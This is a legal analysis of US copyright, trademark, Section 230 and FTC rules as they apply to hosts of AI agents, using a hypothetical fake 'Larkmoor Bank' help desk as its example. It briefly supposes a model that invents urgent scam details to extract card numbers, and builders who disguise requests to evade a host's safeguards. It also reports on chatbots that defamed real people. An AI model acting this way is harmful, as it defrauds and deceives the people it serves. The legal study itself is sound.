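In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent the internet provider Cox Communications over 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests, and over the two years it terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was contributorily liable because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

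On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement (actively encouraged it through specific acts) or that the service is *tailored to infringement* (has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use). Knowing about infringement and doing nothing is not enough to prove intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make it harder for copyright owners to sue AI companies and online marketplaces over what their users do.

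Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result. She would have kept the older doctrine of aiding and abetting, under which a court can infer intent when someone acts knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow. In her view, Cox was not liable under that test either, because it knew only that someone using a given connection had infringed, and that could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

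A host knows much more than Cox did, since each agent belongs to one account and the host stores its instructions. White & Case's *The Cox effect* makes a similar point about shopping sites, whose sellers usually register individually, and advises the sites not to assume that *Cox* protects them completely. Under Justice Sotomayor's test, which only two justices support, a host that kept running an agent after reading its instructions to impersonate a bank would have little defense.

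Later in 2026 the Court applied the same reasoning to patents in *Hikma v. Amarin*, where a drug company accused a generic manufacturer of using labelling and marketing to encourage doctors to use the generic drug in a way that infringed a patent. The Court unanimously held that inducement requires affirmative steps, and that vague statements combined with speculation about how others may act are not enough. Encouragement can be implicit if it is affirmative and clear to its audience. A host that offers a template for "a support agent for your company" is therefore unlikely to be inducing impersonation, even if some builders enter another company's name.

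### Does trademark law have to follow?

The commentary in The Trademark Reporter argues that the reasoning of *Cox* will probably push trademark law in the same direction. Judges derived contributory liability in both fields from general tort law, and intermediaries have the same difficulty policing users whether those users copy songs or logos. The commentary also notes that the Supreme Court described the trademark test as narrower than the copyright test in *Sony v. Universal*, yet since *Cox* the trademark test has been easier for plaintiffs to meet. Bernstein does not habitually defend platforms, and in 2011 he co-wrote an article in favour of a "reasonable anticipation" standard, which would have demanded more of online marketplaces than *Tiffany* did.

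The main obstacle to applying *Cox* to trademarks is *Inwood*. As Ochoa points out, the standard that the Court rejected in *Cox* is almost identical to the *Inwood* test, yet the Court did not mention *Inwood*. Under *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson* (1989), lower courts may not treat a Supreme Court precedent as overruled merely because a later decision has weakened its reasoning. There are also substantive reasons to treat copyright and trademark differently. The Court has often cited a "historic kinship" between copyright and patent law, but it has declined to extend this to trademarks, which exist partly to protect customers from deception. Illegal music sharing does not cause the kind of harm a customer suffers when she gives her card number to a fake bank.

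Defendants can answer *Inwood* with *Tiffany*, where the Second Circuit noted that the Supreme Court had applied only *Inwood*'s inducement branch and had expressly left the knowledge branch unapplied. A bold judge could treat the knowledge branch as a passing remark. A more cautious one could adopt the paraphrase in *Sony v. Universal*, which mentions a supplier who "knew" of the mislabelling and leaves out "reason to know". The second reading would end liability for general knowledge, and perhaps for willful blindness, but a host that ignored a precise notice would still be liable.

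As of 6 December 2026, no court is known to have settled whether the *Cox* standard applies to contributory trademark claims. In *Pepaj v. Barcode* (22 July 2026), a federal court in Washington, D.C., dismissed such a claim against an alleged infringer's landlord. The judge wrote in a footnote that the court did not need to decide whether *Cox* applied, because the plaintiffs had not come close to meeting its standard. The landlord had not encouraged any infringement, and the judge found it nonsensical to suggest that tenants could use a building only for online trademark violations. The footnote also compares a landlord to an internet provider, since both supply general commercial services, and other defendants will quote that comparison.

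Copyright plaintiffs, meanwhile, are losing quickly. Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* reports two rulings in *Lee v. SBS*, a California case about karaoke machines loaded with allegedly infringing songs. eBay had removed the listings the plaintiff reported but would not promise to keep new ones off the site. The court dismissed the claim against eBay in July 2026 and the claim against YouTube in August. The plaintiff had no lawyer, so neither ruling was a hard test of the law. Goldman thinks eBay would have won under the old law too, though later and at greater cost.

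For now, trial courts will probably keep applying the knowledge branch in trademark cases and avoid choosing between the standards when a claim fails under both. The choice will matter when a host has ignored a valid complaint.

### Larkmoor's agent under both standards

The table shows the likely outcome if the builder has infringed and the bank sues the host for contributory infringement.

| What happened | *Inwood*, as applied in *Tiffany* and *Redbubble* | *Cox*, if it extends to trademarks |
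|---|---|---|
| Nobody has complained about the agent | Not liable, unless willfully blind | Not liable |
| The host ignores one precise notice | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
| The same builder keeps re-uploading the agent, and the host removes each copy but leaves the account open | Liability increasingly likely | Probably not liable |

Under *Tiffany*, a host isn't liable just because it knows that its directory attracts fake banks. The case is harder when nobody has notified the host about an agent but the host's own software has flagged it. For example, an automatic check might mark "Larkmoor Bank Support" as probable impersonation, and the alert might sit unread in a queue. The alert identifies a particular listing, which Tiffany's letters never did. Larkmoor would argue that the host had reason to know, and the host would argue that no person knew. No court has decided such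 a case about an agent. A backlog looks like carelessness, which falls short of willful blindness, but telling staff to ignore the queue would look much more like willful blindness.

The knowledge branch fits best if the bank sends a link, a screenshot, its registration number and a request to remove the agent, and the host does nothing. The host may still win if the notice was wrong, for example because the agent was the volunteer's honestly labelled guide, since there is then no infringement to contribute to. If the agent was an impostor, the bank could seek damages under the Lanham Act's counterfeiting rules. These allow a court to award damages without proof of loss, up to $2 million per mark for each type of goods or services if the infringement was willful. The bank would have to show that the rules cover a free help desk, which is open to argument.

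Under *Cox*, the same silence would not make the host liable. Larkmoor could argue that the "service" is the individual agent, which has no lawful use, but the court in *Lee v. SBS* looked at eBay's marketplace as a whole, and a general agent service has many lawful uses. The bank would do better to look for evidence that the host promoted the impostor. White & Case discusses *Pinkfong v. Alibaba* (2025), in which the owner of the "Baby Shark" brand alleged that Alibaba had given merchants selling counterfeits "Verified Supplier" status and had bought the owner's trademarks as search keywords to promote their goods. A New York court let the claim proceed, but that was before *Cox*, and it is unclear whether such allegations would now show intent. A "verified" badge on Larkmoor's impostor would raise the same question.

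**Repeated re-uploads.** Sometimes the host removes the agent each time the bank complains, but the same builder publishes it again a few days later. The knowledge branch concerns a person whom the supplier knows to be infringing, so removing individual listings is eventually not enough. eBay avoided liability partly because it suspended repeat offenders. The Ninth Circuit also said that removing listings and taking appropriate action against repeat infringers may well be enough for a large marketplace. A host that leaves the account open after the third fake Larkmoor desk is closer to Google in *Rosetta Stone*.

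The builder will probably switch to a new account. If both accounts use the same payment card, the host has evidence connecting them but may never have compared them. Failing to compare them is willful blindness only if the host suspected the link and chose not to check. Larkmoor can make it harder for the host to plead ignorance by pointing out the resemblance between the accounts in its next notice.

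Under *Cox*, even a long series of re-uploads would probably not make the host liable, since Cox kept serving customers after as many as a dozen warnings. Larkmoor would then have to argue that the host itself used Larkmoor's name, and other trademark owners would make the same argument. Goldman expects copyright owners to try to stretch direct liability this way.

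## Does Section 230 shield the host in the United States?

The trademark claims belong to Larkmoor, but the customer who typed her card number into the fake help desk has also lost money, and the host may be the only party she can find. She cannot sue under the Lanham Act, because the Supreme Court said in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that it gives deceived consumers no claim. She would have to sue under state law for fraud, negligence, or violation of a consumer protection statute, and Section 230 blocks many such claims against online services. It very probably blocks hers if the builder wrote the lie, but the law is unsettled if the host's own model composed it.

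### Three conditions

Under subsection (c)(1), the core of Section 230, no provider or user of an online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information" that came from "another information content provider". A defendant must therefore show that it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the information. Larkmoor's host plainly runs such a service, because the definition in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* (2017) covers any system that gives many users access to a server.

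Whether a claim treats the host as a publisher depends on the duty the plaintiff wants the court to enforce. If the host could perform that duty only by checking, editing or deleting what users post, the claim fails, whatever the plaintiff calls it. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a man had published fake Yahoo profiles of his former girlfriend, with nude photographs, and strangers began to contact her at work. The Ninth Circuit rejected her negligence claim because removing profiles is something a publisher does. But she also alleged that a Yahoo executive had promised to deal with the profiles and then done nothing, and the court let her sue over the promise.

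In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), people cheated by advertisers on Facebook likewise lost their negligence claim but could argue that Meta had broken its own terms of service. Such a claim requires a concrete promise, though. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the case about AI-generated advertisements, the judge read Meta's terms on fraud as aspirations that created no binding duty. A host that only forbids builders to impersonate companies has probably made no promise to its users.

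A warning does not remove the shield either. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained repeatedly and said America Online was slow to act. The Fourth Circuit held that the complaints made no difference, because a service that became liable on notice would delete whatever anyone complained about. So if one customer reports "Larkmoor Bank Support" on Monday and another loses money to it on Tuesday, the second customer still has no claim against the host over the listing. Under the *Inwood* test, by contrast, a precise notice from the bank would probably have made the host liable to the bank.

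### Why the bank can sue and the customer often cannot

The bank is in a better position because, under Section 230(e)(2), Section 230 does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". Trademark law is intellectual property law, so the host has no Section 230 defence to infringement or false association claims under the Lanham Act, whether the bank alleges direct or contributory liability. In *Gucci v. Hall* (2001), the New York case on innocent publishers, the court reached that result for a web-hosting company.

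The federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property law covers state law. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of adult photographs sued companies that provided hosting and card payments to websites using its pictures and its models' identities. The Ninth Circuit read "intellectual property" to mean only federal intellectual property. State laws differ widely, and the judges thought exposing every website to all of them would defeat Congress's purpose. They therefore held that Section 230 shielded the companies from the claim under California's right of publicity.

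The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held the opposite in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A dating advertisement on Facebook had used a security-camera photograph of Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader. Two of the three judges held that the exclusion also covers state intellectual property law, and that Pennsylvania's right of publicity qualifies.

The disagreement matters little to a bank, since the Lanham Act covers most of what state trademark law does. It could decide the case for the celebrities in the Meta chatbot affair, because their best claim is the right of publicity, which arises under state law. Many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware and can be sued there, so a plaintiff with a state claim may be able to choose a federal court that follows *Hepp*.

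The Lanham Act also contains claims that have nothing to do with trademarks. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), one maker of security software sued another for labelling its programs as potentially unwanted. Enigma brought a false advertising claim under Section 43(a) and argued that Section 230's intellectual property exclusion applied because the Lanham Act is an intellectual property statute. The Ninth Circuit held that the exclusion applies only if the claim itself involves intellectual property. Suppose an agent called "Savings Coach" falsely tells people that Larkmoor is about to fail and that they should move their deposits elsewhere. The agent does not pose as the bank, so Section 230 would still shield the host from a false advertising claim.

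The table shows the position when the builder wrote the offending text and the host merely displayed it.

| Claim against the host | Plaintiff | Does Section 230 block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark infringement or false association under the Lanham Act | Larkmoor | No |
| Trademark infringement under state law | Larkmoor | Yes in the Ninth Circuit, no in the Third |
| False advertising that does not involve Larkmoor's mark | Larkmoor | Yes, under *Enigma* |
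| Fraud, negligence or breach of state consumer law | The customer | Usually |
| Breach of the host's own concrete promise | The customer | No |

The bank can therefore sue over the damage to its name, but the customer cannot recover her savings from the same company over the same listing. She can get around this by showing that the information did not come from "another information content provider."

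### Whose information is the listing?

An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company can therefore be the provider of some content on its site and only the host of the rest.

The leading case on "development" is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site, which matched people looking for flatmates, required subscribers to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and gave them an empty box for additional comments. The court refused to shield the required questions and the resulting profiles but did shield the comment box. Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that the prompt beside the box was generic and did not encourage illegal comments. A website helps to develop unlawful content only if it contributes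 materially to what is unlawful about it. The Sixth Circuit put this more sharply in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), defining a material contribution as "being responsible for what makes the displayed content allegedly unlawful".

A form that asks the builder for an agent's name and description closely resembles the comment box. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), a user filled out a dating site's questionnaire to publish a fake profile of an actress, and the Ninth Circuit shielded the site because the user had chosen the answers. The listing version of the Larkmoor agent is very similar, so the host should win against the customer.

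The host's defense is weaker if it does more than provide the form. If a builder asks ChatGPT to draft the settings for a "help desk for Larkmoor customers" and it writes "Official Larkmoor Bank Support", the host's model added the word "official". Helping builders in person is risky too. *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025) concerned what Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) calls a type of app store, for software that changes how vehicles run. The Second Circuit let the government's suit continue because the company had allegedly worked with makers of the illegal software.

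Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated TikTok's algorithmic recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child as the company's own speech. The Second and Ninth Circuits have shielded recommendations of users' content. A host that recommends an agent called "Larkmoor Bank Support" to people who have been asking about their accounts would therefore be at more risk in the Third Circuit than in the Second or Ninth.

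### Whose words are the model's replies?

On one reading of the statute, the model is an elaborate tool that carries out the builder's instructions. The definition of an interactive computer service extends to software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which suggests that Congress did not expect services to pass on users' text unchanged. The help desk's greeting is unlawful because it claims to be Larkmoor, and the builder supplied that claim. Under the *Dirty World* test, the host would then have contributed only the phrasing, which is not what makes the greeting unlawful.

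In a related argument in Reason, internet-law scholar Jess Miers says developers should not be liable when a user deliberately evades their safeguards. Her argument is strongest when a host has told its model never to pose as a real company and a builder disguises his request to get around that rule.

On the other reading, the host's model writes the words, so the host provided them. Christopher Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the section, takes this view of chatbots in Reason. Cox (2022) describes the law's principle as holding people who create illegal content responsible for it and denying protection to platforms that are complicit in creating it. The text largely supports him, because the phrase "in whole or in part" means that a company can share authorship with a user and still be a provider. Eric Goldman, who usually defends Section 230, has suggested that model and user may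 be co-creators. If they are, the host would lose its shield on the ordinary reading of that phrase.

Section 230's reference to software that can "digest" content does not protect the host, because that language defines who runs an interactive computer service, and a company can run one and also be a content provider. Justice Gorsuch made a similar point at oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), remarking that AI now generates material that goes beyond choosing or digesting content. The Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

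Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, answers the objection that a model only rearranges what others have written. She cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and nobody thinks this excuses libel. She adds that shielding AI companies would leave some victims with no one to sue, because no human wrote the false sentence. Baughman represents a plaintiff against Google, so she has an interest in the question. Her last argument is also weaker for the instructed version of the Larkmoor agent, where a human wrongdoer exists, even if he is hard to find.

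Villanueva finds a better analogy in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022). The defendant collected court and other public records, and the plaintiffs alleged that its own processing had made them inaccurate. The Fourth Circuit refused to apply Section 230 to those claims, even though the raw records came from others. The court also considered separately who had provided each piece of information. That approach suits AI agents, because a single reply may contain several false statements from different sources.

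### Rulings on generated text

In *Bouck v. Meta*, swindlers had advertised a Chinese penny stock on Facebook and Instagram, planning to push up its price and then sell their own shares. Investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used the swindlers' message to generate new text and images for the advertisements. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the swindlers' "inspiration", but considered the language "still the creation of Meta".

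On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which arose from the same kind of fraud. Those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he held that Section 230 protects spreading other people's content. Under the two rulings, protection depends on whether the company composed the message or only distributed it.

Despite the Bouck plaintiffs' earlier victory, the judge dismissed their case on 11 June 2026 under a 1998 federal statute that bars certain state-law suits over false statements in connection with securities. The judge reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the advertisements, the suit was about Meta's false statements, so the statute applied. According to Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), another judge of the same court followed this reasoning in two similar cases in July.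 The statute would not bar a suit by a customer who lost her bank balance to a fake help desk, since she bought no securities. She could still rely on the March reasoning on Section 230.

Other cases about generated text concern defamation, where a business cannot rely on an intellectual property claim. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. PPC Land reports that some told the company a Google search had turned up a settled lawsuit by the state attorney general over its sales practices, but the state had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 over statements it attributes to AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. It alleges that the claim about the lawsuit appeared nowhere else on the internet, including in the sources cited. The case was still pending in February 2026, when Baughman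 wrote that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI.

Five months later, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams let another such case go ahead in Delaware. The activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal record. He says he complained twice to Google's legal department before any of them appeared. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to third parties or actual malice, which a public figure must prove by showing that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Judge Adams rejected all three arguments at this stage. Google did not base its motion on Section 230, and it accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory.

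OpenAI also did not claim Section 230 protection in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case about a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. It won in May 2025 on ordinary defamation law, partly because the output came with warnings about errors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a company has little reason to risk an adverse ruling on Section 230 when it can win on other grounds. Character.AI had not claimed the protection either in the litigation described by Fortune (2025). These choices suggest that the companies' lawyers doubt the defence, and they explain why so few judges have ruled on it.

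### The instructed and unprompted versions

If the builder instructed the model to impersonate the business, the host's protection may depend on how much the model added. Suppose the instructions contain the exact greeting "Welcome to Larkmoor Bank support" and the model repeats it. The builder provided that sentence just as if he had typed it into a web page, so Section 230 should protect the host. Suppose instead that the instructions tell the model to pose as Larkmoor and obtain card numbers with whatever story works. The model tells a customer that someone in another city has just tried to empty her account, gives her a case number and warns her that she has ten minutes. The host's protection may be weaker here because the model devised the details that persuaded her, even though the builder ordered the deception.

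Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, the host loses the shield for those details, and perhaps for the greeting too if the model worded it. Under the *Dirty World* test, the host can still argue that the builder's order made all of it unlawful. A trial judge in northern California would probably deny a motion to dismiss the customer's case. The outcome on appeal is much harder to predict because the Ninth Circuit has not yet decided how its material contribution test applies to generated text.

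Section 230's protection is weakest for unprompted output, because nobody else "provided" the statement that the customer had reached Larkmoor's support team. The host could argue that the people whose writing trained the model provided it, but none of them wrote that this agent belonged to Larkmoor.

A host that rents its model from a supplier could also argue that the supplier is "another information content provider" and that the host merely displayed the supplier's output. If that argument succeeded, the host would keep its Section 230 protection, and the supplier would face the customer's claim without it. The argument is plausible if the host passes messages along unchanged, but weaker if it adds its own instructions or trains the model further. No court is known to have ruled on it.

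Even if Section 230 does not protect the host, the customer must still prove a legal wrong, and the theory that defeats Section 230 can make that harder, as it did for the plaintiffs in *Bouck*. Fraud generally requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and a host is least likely to know about a claim that its model made up in a private conversation. Negligence requires a duty of care, which courts are often reluctant to recognise for purely financial losses. The warnings that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would help a host less, because a notice that the model makes mistakes gives a customer no reason to doubt that she has reached the real business's help desk.

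Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI may produce the first ruling on whether Section 230 covers agents that users configure. According to the Commonwealth, a psychiatrist character claimed a state licence and gave an invalid number. Section 230 contains no general exception for state governments, and subsection (e)(3) bars state-law claims that are inconsistent with it. If Character.AI invokes Section 230, the court will have to decide whether the user who created the character also provided the licence number. No ruling on that point is known as of 6 December 2026.

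### Why moderating does not forfeit the shield

A host might fear that checking agents will make it responsible for those it misses. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to reverse a court decision that had created a similar risk for online services. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated a service as the publisher of its users' messages because it had screened its message boards for offensive content. Section 230's stated aims include removing "disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies".

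Subsection (c)(1) therefore does not require a service to be passive or neutral about what it carries. Publishers decide what to publish and what to withdraw, so a host that removes nine fake banks keeps its protection for the tenth. A host can also use software to make those decisions. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a website did not lose its Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate content.

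Subsection (c)(2) separately protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access" to material that the service considers objectionable. If the host mistakes the volunteer's "Unofficial guide to Larkmoor accounts" for an impostor and deletes it, the volunteer will therefore have difficulty suing. In *Enigma*, however, the Ninth Circuit refused to protect blocking that was allegedly meant to harm a competitor, so a host with its own banking assistant should be careful about deleting rival assistants on the pretext that they impersonate someone. Baughman argues that (c)(2) does not protect the host's own generated output, because it assumes that the service is restricting someone else's material.

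A host can keep the shield while checking its agents, but where the shield does not apply, the results of those checks may become evidence of what the host knew. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that only software had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements. Judge Seeborg called this "confounding" and said that Meta could not plead ignorance on the ground that a program had done the first check. He was discussing whether Meta had aided fraud under state law, not trademark infringement, but Larkmoor would still cite the passage if an automatic alert about its impostor had sat unread in the host's queue. Goldman criticises the judge for not examining when a machine's detection counts as a company's knowledge.

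### Appeals and pending bills

Section 230 has been valuable to hosts partly because it ends lawsuits early, before the expensive exchange of documents and witness statements. The Ninth Circuit reduced that advantage on 10 August 2026, when a panel dismissed Meta's appeals from rulings denying it Section 230 protection, in an opinion by Judge Nguyen, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Companies in the western states the court covers generally cannot appeal such a denial immediately and must continue with the case. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* because services will face longer and costlier suits even when Section 230 should protect them. A host with an uncertain defence over generated replies now has more reason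 to settle.

Congress has considered removing the uncertainty. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have withdrawn the shield from claims involving generative AI. It lapsed when that Congress ended. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of senators that included Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin proposed repealing the whole section after a two-year delay. That bill is not known to have passed either chamber. The text of Section 230 in PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, marked as updated on 23 September 2026, has an exception for sex trafficking, which Congress added in 2018, but none for AI. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

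## What do American consumer protection rules require of the host?

Section 230 is only a defence, so a customer or regulator who gets past it must still show that the host broke a rule. The main candidate is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on cheating consumers enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The states have similar statutes. These laws plainly forbid what the builder of a fake Larkmoor help desk does. They require much less of the company that hosts it, mainly that it not lie to consumers itself and that it act once it knows someone else is lying to them.

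People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 total (FTC, 2026). That figure covers imposter scams of every kind, not only those on AI services.

### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is *deceptive* if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent to mislead. A practice is *unfair* if it does consumers substantial harm, or probably will, and they have no reasonable way to avoid it. The harm must also be greater than any benefit the practice brings to consumers or competition. Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, so neither the bank nor its customer can.

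To prove deception, the FTC must attribute the agent's false statement to the host, which again raises the question of whose words the agent's replies are. The FTC can avoid that question by proving instead that the way the host runs its service is unfair.

The FTC successfully sued a company over fraud committed by its users in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran Qchex, a website where users could create and send cheques drawn on any bank account whose details they typed in. It did little to check that users controlled those accounts, and fraudsters drew cheques on strangers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit rejected Neovi's argument that the fraudsters, not Neovi, had caused the harm, because the company had built and controlled the system and knew how often people abused it.

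An agent service can look rather like Qchex. A builder types in a bank's name, nobody checks whether the bank agreed, and the host's system produces messages that seem to come from the bank. Neovi's general knowledge of abuse counted heavily against it, though such knowledge is not enough for trademark liability under *Tiffany*. But Qchex had an extraordinary amount of fraud, and Neovi froze more than 13,000 accounts because of it. GPTracker counted fewer than three misused agents per thousand, so a court would weigh large benefits against the harm. The main risk under *Neovi* is to a host that knows impostors are common on its service and still skips a cheap check that would stop most of them.

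Section 230 may protect even that host, because it also applies to claims by the FTC. In *FTC v. Match Group* (2022), a federal court in Texas applied it to the agency's claims about fraudsters' messages on a dating site.

### The Impersonation Rule

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not recover money for victims through the legal process it usually used. The agency can still seek that money another way when someone breaks a specific FTC rule, and it expected this to be the main benefit of its Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses (16 CFR Part 461), in force since 1 April 2024.

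The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* prohibits falsely posing as a business or misrepresenting affiliation with, or endorsement by, a business, whether directly or by implication. The falsehood must be *material*, which the Rule defines as likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services. The Rule binds anyone the FTC can sue, which excludes banks and most nonprofits, but it protects both from impostors.

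The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) explains the final text and lists examples of prohibited conduct. One example, creating a website "or other electronic service" that impersonates a business's name or logo, closely fits Larkmoor's listing version. The FTC added the materiality requirement after commenters raised concerns about costumes and satire, so someone who publishes an obvious parody of a bank faces little risk under the rule.

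The builder of the listing or instructed version plainly violates the Rule. A court can order him to repay his victims without proof of intent. To obtain civil penalties, the FTC must show that he knew his conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly imply that he knew. Someone who copies a bank's logo to collect card numbers is unlikely to succeed by claiming ignorance. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and the FTC normally adjusts it for inflation each January.

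By late October 2026 the FTC had won more than $80 million for consumers since the Rule took effect, according to Newsroom America, and had taken down 19 websites that posed as the FTC. In *FTC v. Superior Servicing* (2024) it accused a student-loan business of falsely claiming ties to the Department of Education. In *FTC v. Accelerated Debt Settlement* (2025) it accused debt-relief sellers of posing as consumers' own banks. The FTC began its case against Doxo, an online bill-payment service, under its older powers. Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees* reports that Doxo settled claims that it hid fees and used advertisements to impersonate the companies its users were trying to pay.

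In each of these cases, the FTC alleged that the defendant itself was the impostor. Doxo is the defendant most like a platform, but the FTC pursued it over its own advertisements. As of 6 December 2026, the FTC is not known to have used the Rule against a company for hosting someone else's impostor.

### When the Rule reaches the host

The FTC explained in 2024 that a court must find that the defendant made an express or implied misrepresentation. In the listing version, the host can argue that the builder made the misrepresentation. In the instructed version, whether the host made it depends on whether a court treats the model's wording as the host's own statement, as Judge Seeborg did with Meta's generated advertisements in *Bouck*.

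The FTC's case is strongest when the agent impersonates a business without being prompted. The host's lack of intent would not be a defense, and a court could make it repay customers for a statement that none of its staff knew about. The host would not owe civil penalties until someone told it about the problem or the circumstances made the problem obvious. As in a trademark claim, one odd reply might not be enough to prove the case.

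A host can also break the Rule or Section 5 through its own statements. If it puts a "verified business" badge on "Larkmoor Bank Support" without checking, the host is itself claiming that the agent represents Larkmoor. A host would face the same liability risk if an employee built an agent for it that impersonated a bank, much as a Meta employee built chatbots impersonating Taylor Swift.

### The abandoned proposal on suppliers

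The FTC's original draft, from October 2022, went further and would have prohibited anyone from providing the "means and instrumentalities" for impersonation, an old phrase for giving someone else the tools to deceive. Supporters pointed out that many scammers operate abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, but depend on American internet and payment companies.

Other commenters objected that the draft did not require the supplier to know about the fraud, so it could have punished companies that unknowingly supplied fraudsters. The FTC left the provision out of the final Rule. On 1 March 2024, the day it published that Rule, it proposed a narrower version covering suppliers who knew or had reason to know that their goods or services would be used for impersonation. Legal Dive noted that such a provision could affect companies whose AI tools let users impersonate businesses.

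The narrower version also met resistance, mostly from technology groups (Federal Register, 2024). The Consumer Technology Association asked whether companies would have to police misuse of their products, and what that would cost. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, said the FTC had not identified any incident of a supplier passing on a false statement. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's position that the proposal would leave the law unchanged and create no compliance costs. By contrast, the consumer group Truth in Advertising, whose *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* gives a timeline, wanted a ban on supplying tools to people known to use them for deception.

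In the same notice, published on 26 December 2024, the FTC said it would not proceed with the supplier provision "at this time". A hearing in January 2025 covered only a separate proposal to protect individuals from impersonation. The FTC is not known to have revived the supplier provision since.

Conduct that the dropped provision would have covered is still subject to Section 5, which the FTC maintained already forbids supplying the means to deceive. A host's exposure therefore depends on how far that older doctrine extends. The FTC applied it to a generative AI tool in *Rytr*.

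### The Rytr case

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts, story plots, and reviews and testimonials. The FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, describes how the review tool invented details that customers had not supplied. Someone who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less. Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and one had generated over 39,200 in a month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

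The FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the means to deceive, arguing that its review tool had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and the final order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews.

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, and their statements appear in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). Ferguson traced the doctrine to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer had sold shops clothing with false wool labels. The shops knew the truth, but the Supreme Court still held the manufacturer responsible for giving them the means to defraud their customers. Ferguson wrote that later cases concerned either products and marketing claims that were themselves deceptive or products that had no honest use,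 and that a tool that can draft both honest and fake reviews fits neither category. He argued that under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be breaking the law.

Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a useful tool can be liable if it knows or has reason to know that a particular customer will deceive people with it. His example was *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous name to another company, knew that the licensee was misleading buyers about who had made the clocks, and did nothing.

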